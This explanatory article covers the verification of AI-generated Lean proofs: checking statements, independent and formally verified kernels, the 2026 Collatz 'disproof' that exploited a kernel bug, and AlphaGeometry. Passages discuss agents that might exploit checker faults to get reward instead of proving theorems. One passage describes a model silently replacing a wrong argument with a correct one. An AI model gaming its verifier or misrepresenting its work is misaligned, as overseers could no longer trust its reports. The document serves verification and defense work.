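Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway, because a definition only has to make grammatical sense. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without exposing it.

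Alpöge's code proves a statement called `RiemannHypothesis`, which is defined in a few lines. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2, which Lean writes as `s.re = 1 / 2`. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign it one.

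This definition was already part of Mathlib and was not written by Alpöge or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. The definition is short, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which could also be wrong. Loeffler and Stoll's project offers some reassurance because it also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a wrong definition would probably have interfered with that proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested the proof against a different statement mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis.

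Other Lean proofs are worse in this respect. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but it published the code alongside the papers, and readers who saw "with Lean proof" could wrongly conclude that it did.

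### Does the code compile?

Compiling a proof this long takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its earlier 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't endorse the proof until the code compiled, and got temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in principle delete files.

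Sutherland (2026) kept a public log of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people then compiled the code and got the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a rebuild on a machine with no network connection that reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the export exactly. Because the exports were identical, everyone was checking the same proof.

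Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo compiled it too, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run the checks. Claude Code only started programs whose results anyone could reproduce, and many people with no connection to Anthropic did so. The checks therefore did not depend on trusting Claude, which is also credited with the proof.

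### Does it prove exactly that statement?

The code ends with a theorem called `riemannHypothesis`, but the theorem might not state the Riemann hypothesis. A file among the 17 million lines of code could define a different zeta function or change the meaning of a symbol. Members of the Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without a proof. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this file. A comparison tool built into con-leche, a separately written proof checker, also confirmed the match.

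An altered copy of Mathlib could have invalidated this comparison. Sutherland checked the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files against the official ones and found them identical, byte for byte. The checks also covered four other theorems in the release, including the version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family whose simplest member is the zeta function.

Lean listed only its three standard axioms for the five theorems, and Rubinstein scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. These checks matter because code can compile even if it assumes something it doesn't prove. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to zeta functions of certain number systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the extension's code compiles but uses three extra axioms in place of theorems from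 the literature. Someone still has to check that each axiom matches its theorem, so for now the extension is less secure than the original.

### Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through, so people also ran several independently written checkers.

| Checker | Result for the Riemann proof | Reported running time | Published soundness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
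| Lean's official kernel | Accepted | Not given | No |
| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | No |
| lean4lean | Accepted, with a higher step limit for five files | Not given | No |
| con-leche | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Yes |
| con-ron | Accepted | Not given | Yes |

Some news reports got the last column wrong. ENTER.CO, for example, attributes a soundness proof to nanoda and con-leche, but the Lean and Mathlib communities attribute one only to con-leche and con-ron. Those two programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. This proof addresses the risk that Lean's logic is inconsistent, which extra checkers alone do not. Independently written checkers may have different bugs, but they all implement the same logic, so if it were inconsistent, they could all work correctly and still accept a proof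 of something false.

The soundness proof covers con-leche's source code, so a bug in the compiler could still cause a wrong answer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) gives this as the reason for con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another language with a different compiler.

Sutherland's log also contains a case in which these checkers were too strict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. The older versions were incomplete but not unsound, and this caused a few hours' delay.

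Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that using one computer program to check another's work is circular. It answers that the two programs are of different kinds, because a language model works statistically and a proof checker follows exact rules. The two are not entirely separate here, since Claude also wrote the checker con-leche, under a Lean developer's supervision. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, and both that kernel and the independently written nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

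### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, again written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length. Both prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checking programs found no errors.

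Other people had already tried to shorten the proof by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that they could remove only about 8%, and even that version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up just 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds mathematical tools that Mathlib lacks. There was little dead code to delete, and the proof was long because its arguments were long, so Sernau's team had to change the arguments. They expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

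Lean accepted both the 17-million-line original and the 76,000-line version, even though only one of the original's roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. If training rewards only acceptance by Lean, it does not favor shorter or clearer proofs. For this reason, the mathematician Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, expects AI to soon produce proofs that no human could understand in a lifetime.

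The five days between the versions count somewhat against this prediction, because Claude could produce a shorter proof once people asked for one. The checker helped by letting Sernau's team discard whole arguments and confirm within hours that the new version still proved the same theorems. The proof now builds in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server. But a short Lean proof is still not an explanation, and no mathematician had read the compact version in full when Sernau released it.

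### Correct but not understood

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet. That included Alpöge, who admitted he had presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

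The objection that this is not enough predates the Riemann proof. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a result on the equations of fluid motion, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies use famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that for mathematicians, solving a problem is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

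Gamburd makes a historical version of the argument. When a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases for the four-color theorem in 1976, people had devised the strategy and knew why the theorem followed from those cases. Computers did more of the work in later proofs, but some human still understood why each theorem was true. Gamburd sees the OpenAI result as the point where that stopped. A certificate shows only that the steps of a proof are valid and doesn't explain why anyone would have chosen them.

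One reply is that people were never that reliable at checking proofs by reading them. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Xataka recounts that 12 referees spent four years on it and ended up "99%" sure. Hales then spent more than a decade on a formal proof to remove the remaining doubt.

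Another reply is that understanding can come after certification. Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow. Spending several years explaining a proof is also less risky once the proof is known to be correct. Work on explaining the Riemann proof started at once. Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality and that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which the draft proves outright. Root.cz lists two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and says no independent person has fully reviewed them.

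These replies address the worry about correctness better than they address the medalists' objection to the companies' aims. Whether anyone eventually understands the Riemann proof depends on people choosing to do the work, and a checker can accept the proof without that work and offers no reward for it.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The September announcement that provoked the declaration was OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. As Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, mathematicians had been unable since the 1930s to determine whether the equations keep making sense forever when a fluid starts out moving smoothly, or whether part of the fluid can at some moment move infinitely fast. Mathematicians call the second possibility finite-time blow-up. This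 question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

OpenAI's system of about 10,000 agents produced a proof of blow-up in 88 hours. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The result was a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. Lean accepted both this proof and the Riemann proof, but people disagreed about what the accepted blow-up theorem meant.

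The theorem concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force, which Clay's official problem description allows. The description lists four statements, and proving any one counts as a solution. Under alternatives A and B, a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever. Under alternatives C and D, blow-up can happen for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force. Allowing a force gives extra freedom to the prover, who can choose a motion that blows up and then work out what force would produce it. The hard part is keeping that force smooth right up to the moment of blow-up.

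*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force. OpenAI's theorem doesn't settle that version, so it may solve the prize problem as written while leaving open the question many mathematicians had in mind. The Erdős problem about density was similarly ambiguous, but its formal statement could be changed and the agent run again.

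It was also unclear at first whether the Lean statements really expressed alternatives C and D, which is Buzzard's first question. As of September 20, Gamburd knew of no announced audit by outsiders. The question was easier to answer in the Riemann case because the statement was already in a library that OpenAI's rivals and critics also use. A statement about Navier–Stokes has to define a smooth force, a smooth solution and a sufficiently well-behaved starting motion, and any of these definitions could make the theorem easier to prove than intended.

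There is also a dispute over whether the paper and the Lean code contain the same proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the proofs differ. In one lemma of the paper, controlling m derivatives of a function requires m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, because its proof adds up a different series. The Lean code also states a bound on the effect of pressure in a different form and proves it by a substantially different argument.

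They show with a small example how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an OpenAI model a wrong proof of this fact, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it, but the original argument was still wrong.

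Bastounis and colleagues agree that Lean's acceptance establishes the theorem it was given, and they do not say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that Lean's acceptance gives no support to the paper's intermediate steps, which need ordinary refereeing. The same applies to the long AI-written explanations of the Riemann proof. Lean has checked only the code, so a reader who studies an explanation is relying on text that Lean has not checked.

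Lean has verified that a smoothly forced fluid can blow up in the sense defined in OpenAI's code. That theorem doesn't answer the unforced question, and the paper needs separate checking. Gamburd quotes the Clay institute as saying in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* describes a bitter argument about credit, which a proof checker can't settle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, suspects that OpenAI stepped up its effort after hearing of their progress.

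### What a checker cannot settle

OpenAI said in October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces in atomic nuclei. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem, and the claim led to a plainer disagreement over wording. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that Clay's description of the problem rules out this kind of existence proof, which shows that a sequence of approximations must have a limit but establishes too little about that limit. Clay accepts such a proof only together with further results about the limit, such as the "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles, and Woit says OpenAI has not supplied them. If Woit is right, the Lean proof could be correct without solving that part of the problem.

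To catch such a mismatch, a better checker could compare the formal statement with a second one that someone else had written independently, and prove the two equivalent. This would be worth doing, because a mistake would then go undetected only if it were in both. But it wouldn't show whether either statement means the same as Clay's English text, because a proof checker can't take English text as input.

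A language model can compare the formal statement with the English one, and might well notice the mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can do this reliably for every text, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so a model could still be right about most actual theorems. But the model would then be a learned verifier with its own false-accept rate, and nobody could prove it sound without first formally defining what the English means.

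In practice a person reads the statement, and the amount to read varies enormously. For the Riemann hypothesis it is a few lines on top of a library that experts have vetted. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that its statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that formalizing everything in a hurry could do lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read could obviously cause such damage.

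Buzzard's best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is real evidence, but it rules out only some errors. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the true group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof of it would pass. But if a definition were loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and Lean would accept the proof.

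## The false Collatz disproof and faults in proof checkers

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independently written checker, accepted it. The proof was invalid, and this time the problem was in the kernel rather than in the statement of the theorem.

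The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. A real disproof would have to show that some number never does, either because its sequence grows without limit or because it gets stuck in another loop. Kumar's proof instead used a fault in the kernel to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

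On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, and reported the fault. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner, who works at the nonprofit that develops Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

### The missing check

Every expression in Lean has a type, and much of the kernel's work is checking that types match. A function defined on whole numbers can't take a list, and a rule that requires a proof of p can't take a proof of q. The kernel catches a proof step that doesn't follow by detecting the second kind of mismatch.

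The kernel skipped part of this check for definitions of *nested* data types, such as a tree in which each node contains a list of smaller trees. It rewrites such a definition into a simpler form and checks the result. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who explains that some arguments dropped out during the rewriting, so the kernel never checked their types. The fault was in the code that implemented Lean's logic, not in the logic itself. An ordinary proof could not have triggered it by accident, because Lean's front end checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. The program that triggered it bypassed the front end and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

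Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated gap in how it checked another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that gap, and it was fixed in nanoda a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean fault. The disproof depended on both faults, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had recently become available. In that case, faults in different checkers would tend to be found at around the same time.

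### Other faults found in 2026

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find seven ways to derive a contradiction in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and two in nanoda, but none in Lean's official kernel. By the end of July, people had found two in that kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release note of July 22, 2026 describes the fix. Kumar's was the second. The March result came from only one search, and a different model or a more determined person could find what that search had missed.

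A false "proof" can get past Lean even when the kernel is sound. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a fault in how Lean handled text.

For years, people had found very few faults in proof checkers that affected soundness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) gives two reasons why checkers came under suspicion in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and AI was writing more and longer Lean proofs, so people wondered whether an agent might look for a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner calls the second concern theoretical, having never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to.

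That is some comfort, but an observation about current agents is weak evidence about a future one that developers train for a long time against Lean. Training would reward that agent for any accepted proof, including one that used a kernel fault. The agent would first have to find the fault, which is much harder than noticing that a verifier accepts anything containing the word "python". But the year's findings suggest that strong models can find such faults when asked.

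On the Xena blog, Buzzard describes two opposite reactions to all this, both of which he thinks are too simple. One is that a theorem with Lean code is definitely correct. The other is that a Lean check means little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems game their rewards. A kernel fault is at least easy to recover from, because the proofs are still on file and anyone can recheck them once the developers have fixed the kernel.

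### Separating the proof from the program

A Lean file is a program, and Lean runs parts of it while compiling. A malicious file can therefore run code in the same process as the kernel and interfere with the kernel. Exploiting Hulin's fault required this kind of access. The release note points out that a program with it already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The defense is to export the proof to a text file and have a separate program check it. The file lists definitions and proof terms but contains nothing for the checker to run. It is also very long. In an online discussion that Breitner (2026) began in *Lean Kernel Arena*, one participant reported that a basic fact about adding whole numbers, proved in one short line of Lean, took 572 lines when exported.

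Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs, uses exported proofs, so Hulin's fault did not affect it. But a proof could exploit Kumar's fault even when the user ran comparator, according to Lean's release note of July 28, 2026, because the export preserved the invalid definition. Lean's later release notes list more than one kernel fault of this kind. To guard against such a fault, the user needs a second kernel that doesn't share it.

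### The Kernel Arena

To encourage people to write more kernels, Breitner set up the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs different checkers on the same exported proofs. Some of the proofs are valid and others contain a deliberate error. In February 2026 the site had five checkers, and writing the tests had already uncovered problems in nanoda and lean4lean. By late November it listed 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The tests then included 150 valid proofs, 97 invalid ones, and 30 corner cases for which either answer was acceptable.

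| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Valid proofs rejected, of 150 | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| lean4lean | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| con-leche | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| con-ron | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 2 | 1 | 44 |

"No answer" covers tests on which a checker crashed, ran out of time or declined because it doesn't support some feature. Declining is safe, since nobody will mistake it for acceptance.

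Lean Kernel Arena now includes a test for the Collatz fault. *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that an older official kernel, version 4.28, accepts the invalid proof and the current one rejects it. In the late November results, one experimental checker still accepted it. A shared test like this checks every kernel, including future ones, for a fault that one person found. It can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, so rejecting all 97 invalid proofs doesn't establish that a kernel is sound.

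It is also unclear what the tests should count as a correct checker. Breitner noted in February that outside checkers had no clear specification. Their developers had little to go on except the official kernel's behavior, some of which was probably an accident of how it was written. For example, nanoda once accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. The official kernel rejected it, although accepting it did not let anyone prove anything false. Nanoda's developer added the missing check anyway so that the kernels would agree.

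### What a second kernel adds

Hindustan Times gives the usual case for several kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about accidents. Suppose that one invalid proof in a thousand gets past kernel A, and one in a thousand gets past kernel B. If the errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

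The second factor should really be the share of invalid proofs accepted by A that B accepts as well. If B's author copied some of A's code or misread the same rule, that share is higher than one in a thousand. If it is one in ten, then

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

so a hundred times as many invalid proofs get past both kernels. And if B is an exact copy of A, it accepts everything A does, and running it adds nothing.

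Lean4lean is partly a copy of the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one. But Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that it derives directly from the official kernel's code, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". In July it had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for handling data types was a port, so using it to double-check that part of a proof would not have caught the fault.

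Checkers written in different languages can have the same fault. Six of the arena's 36 checkers accept the same invalid proof, and they are written in five languages: Rust, C++, Lean, Fortran and a new language called Vow. Only some of the six are variants of one another. Everyone who writes a kernel has to implement the same complicated rules, and several people will make mistakes on a rule that is easy to get wrong.

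The calculation changes again when someone looks for faults on purpose. If it takes 100 hours to find a usable fault in each kernel, finding one in both takes about 200 hours, plus the work of combining them in a single proof. The second kernel then roughly doubles the work of an attack, far less than the thousandfold improvement in the first calculation. Similarly, if a determined search has a 30% chance of finding a fault in each kernel, it has a 9% chance of finding faults in both.

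A second kernel also limits the time in which a false proof could pass, because both kernels must have an unfixed fault at once. Suppose each kernel has a usable fault for one week in 50. If the timing is independent, those weeks coincide about once in 2,500 weeks, or every 48 years. But a new AI model that can find faults in both kernels makes them more likely to coincide. A user who never updates one of the kernels raises the risk further, since its faults are public and stay unfixed. The copy of nanoda that accepted the Collatz disproof was only a week out of date.

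### How much a kernel should do

Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He argued that kernels like Lean's do too much. In Isabelle and HOL, ordinary code outside the kernel constructs data types such as trees from more basic definitions, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that code makes a definition fail. Lean's kernel handles definitions of data types directly, so a mistake there can let through a false theorem, as happened in July.

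Paulson says he doesn't mean to gloat in the post, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another tomorrow. HOL's original flaw was in its rules for definitions, so a design with a smaller kernel can also go wrong, though it has fewer places where a mistake is dangerous.

De Moura's answer is to have many kernels. In the postmortem, he argues that checking with an independent kernel still works if people keep both kernels up to date, since the disproof needed a different bug in each. Another argument, made earlier in Lean's June 2026 slides, is that when two independent kernels disagree about a proof, at least one must have a bug that neither would have revealed alone. This benefit only requires the kernels to differ somewhere and people to fix whichever is wrong, so it holds even if the failure rates don't multiply.

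De Moura writes that by October Lean came with four extra kernels. A single command exports a project and runs all of them on it in a sandbox, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. If every kernel must accept a proof, a valid proof fails when any one of them wrongly rejects it. Lean4lean, for instance, rejects seven of the arena's valid proofs, including a large one about fluid equations. After a rejection, someone has to find out whether the proof or the kernel is wrong.

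Paulson has the stronger argument about defending against deliberate attacks. Adding kernels makes an attack harder only in proportion to their number, and each new kernel has to implement the same complicated features. The invalid proof that six checkers accept also involves nested types, the feature behind the Collatz fault. But Lean has a huge library that depends on its current logic, so its developers can't simply adopt Isabelle's. They can run more kernels immediately, and they are simplifying the logic to some extent. Breitner mentions a project, the "Kernel Logic Renovation", that is meant to make checkers easier to write.

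### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner considers more kernels a partial remedy and calls verified checkers, which have a soundness proof like con-leche's, "the real fix". If the soundness theorem is right and covers the whole program, there is no fault for an attacker to find.

Kumar helped build Candle, a version of the HOL Light proof assistant that already had such a proof before the events of 2026. The proof extends to the machine code because Candle's developers used a verified compiler. However, HOL Light's logic is much simpler than Lean's, and Candle can't check Lean proofs. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so that people could prove things about the program in the same language, but those proofs cover only parts of it.

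Con-leche was the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a complete proof of consistency. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the program and the proof, and the developer Breitner supervised it. Breitner had gone on leave in July and spent some of that time on experimental work on Lean.

Con-leche's theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each type corresponds to a set, and each proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`. The model follows an earlier one by Carneiro.

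The assumption that set theory is consistent is mild, since most mathematicians already rely on it. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Anyone worried, after July, that the official kernel checked the theorem's proof can have other kernels check it too. The arena includes con-leche's Lean code among its tests, and nanoda accepts it.

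De Moura expects any remaining soundness bug to be in Lean's compiler, which the proof doesn't cover, or in its runtime, the supporting code that compiled programs use for tasks such as handling very large numbers. To make con-ron, the version for a different compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the Rust program follows con-leche's algorithm.

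Con-ron deliberately uses the same algorithm as con-leche, so it is not an independent kernel in the way that nanoda is. In the arena, con-ron and con-leche fail to answer the same number of tests. Running con-ron provides a second check on the compiler and the runtime, while confidence in the algorithm comes from the proof.

Verification hasn't made con-leche slow. On Lean's mathematical library, it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But it supports fewer features, so it declines some of the arena's tests.

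### What "hand-built" means when AI writes the checker

Claude wrote con-leche, and AI translated it to make con-ron, so neither program is literally hand-built. They are still checkers rather than learned verifiers. Like de Bruijn's Automath, they apply fixed rules that people can read, don't change with experience, and use no neural network when checking a proof.

The evidence that a checker works matters more than who wrote it, as another AI-written kernel shows. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an agent running in Claude Code developed that kernel entirely in Vow, a language designed for AI agents. The same page describes the kernel as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but no formal proof supports that description, and the kernel accepts two of the arena's invalid proofs. Con-leche's soundness theorem has a formal proof, and the theorem would be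 just as good no matter who had written the program.

Con-leche still depends on people, who designed Lean's logic and the set-theoretic model and decided which theorem would count as showing that the checker is sound. Someone has to read that theorem, for the same reason that someone had to read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI system could help with any of these tasks, and one has already rewritten a compression library in Lean and proved it correct. But if it chose a soundness theorem that was too weak, the checker could accept false theorems even if the proof were flawless.

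The theorem also supplies part of the specification that Breitner found missing in February. Before con-leche, authors could check whether a checker was too permissive only by comparing it with the official kernel, which had faults of its own. Now they have a separate mathematical standard for what a kernel must never accept. They still have no equivalent standard for which valid proofs it must accept, so they continue to follow the official kernel on that question.

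## AlphaGeometry and its symbolic deduction engine

In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, a hand-written program finds most of the proof itself, whereas a proof kernel only checks proofs it is given. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this program, the *symbolic deduction engine*, derives every fact it can about a diagram, and how a language model suggests a new point when the engine gets stuck. Because the engine searches as well as checks, it is harder to tell how much of the system's success came from learning.

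### The midpoint of an isosceles triangle

The paper's simplest example is a proof that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC. The engine starts with only AB = AC, applies its rules, and runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal. The language model then proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.

The engine runs again with the added facts that BD = DC and that D is on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share AD. The triangles are congruent, so angle ABD equals angle ACD. Because D is on BC, these are the original angles at B and C, and the proof is finished.

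The model contributed one point, and the engine deduced the rest of the proof. If the point had been useless, the engine would have derived some irrelevant facts and stopped again, and the model would have proposed another. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it can't make a false theorem true, because adding a point doesn't change the original triangle.

The engine has two components that take turns. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as the rule about congruent triangles. The other rewrites statements about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them. For example, if a − b = b − c and a − d = d − c, then b and d are both the average of a and c, so b = d. The engine stops when neither component can add anything, usually within seconds or a few minutes.

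The engine also produced all of the model's training data. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced the facts it derived back to the points their proofs needed. Some proofs used a point that wasn't in the theorem's statement, like D above, and the model learned from these which additions are useful. The final collection had 100 million theorems with proofs, none of them from people, and about 9 million of the proofs included added points.

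### Searching is not checking

AlphaGeometry's engine receives only a problem and has to find the proof, whereas Lean's kernel checks a proof it is given. If the engine stops without reaching the goal, the statement may be false, or it may be true but need another point in the diagram or a rule that the engine lacks. The engine is therefore incomplete, and the language model is there to compensate.

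*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, notes that AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine both derives consequences and checks them. A bug in its large body of search code, which is written for speed, can therefore produce a wrong step with no independent kernel to reject it. This seems to have happened at least once. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, checked AlphaGeometry's published proofs and found that the one for problem 1 of the 2020 olympiad is wrong. Its ninth step treats ONM and ONE as the same angle, which is correct only if M, N and E are on one line, and the proof never establishes that. The theorem is true, so the error only took a point off the benchmark score, but a program that tested each step separately might well have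 caught it.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaGeometry's successor, describes such a test, built from the engine itself. It measured how well the system's language models could write whole proofs. For each step, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the engine only the facts that the step cited, allowed it only the rule that the step named, and looked for the claimed conclusion in the output. Restricted to one rule, the engine works as a checker. The models could not complete any full proofs, but most of their steps were valid or at least correct.

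The engine also takes some facts from a drawing. Many rules apply only under certain conditions, such as three points not being on one line. The engine checks these conditions by computing coordinates for one example of the diagram, just as people check them by looking at a figure. Checking them this way makes the rules much easier to apply, but the proof strictly covers only diagrams that meet the same conditions.

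### What the language model added

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2022, translated into a specialized geometry language. The geometric rules alone solved 7, and adding the algebra brought this to 14. Adding suggestions from GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, solved only one more.

The fairest comparison for the trained model was a set of hand-written rules for adding points. One rule extends a line when two equal segments meet at a right angle. With these rules, 250 parallel workers and an hour and a half per problem, the engine solved 18 problems. With the trained model it solved 25, close to the human gold medalists' average of 25.9. The full system still solved 21 when the researchers kept only 8 candidates at each stage instead of 512.

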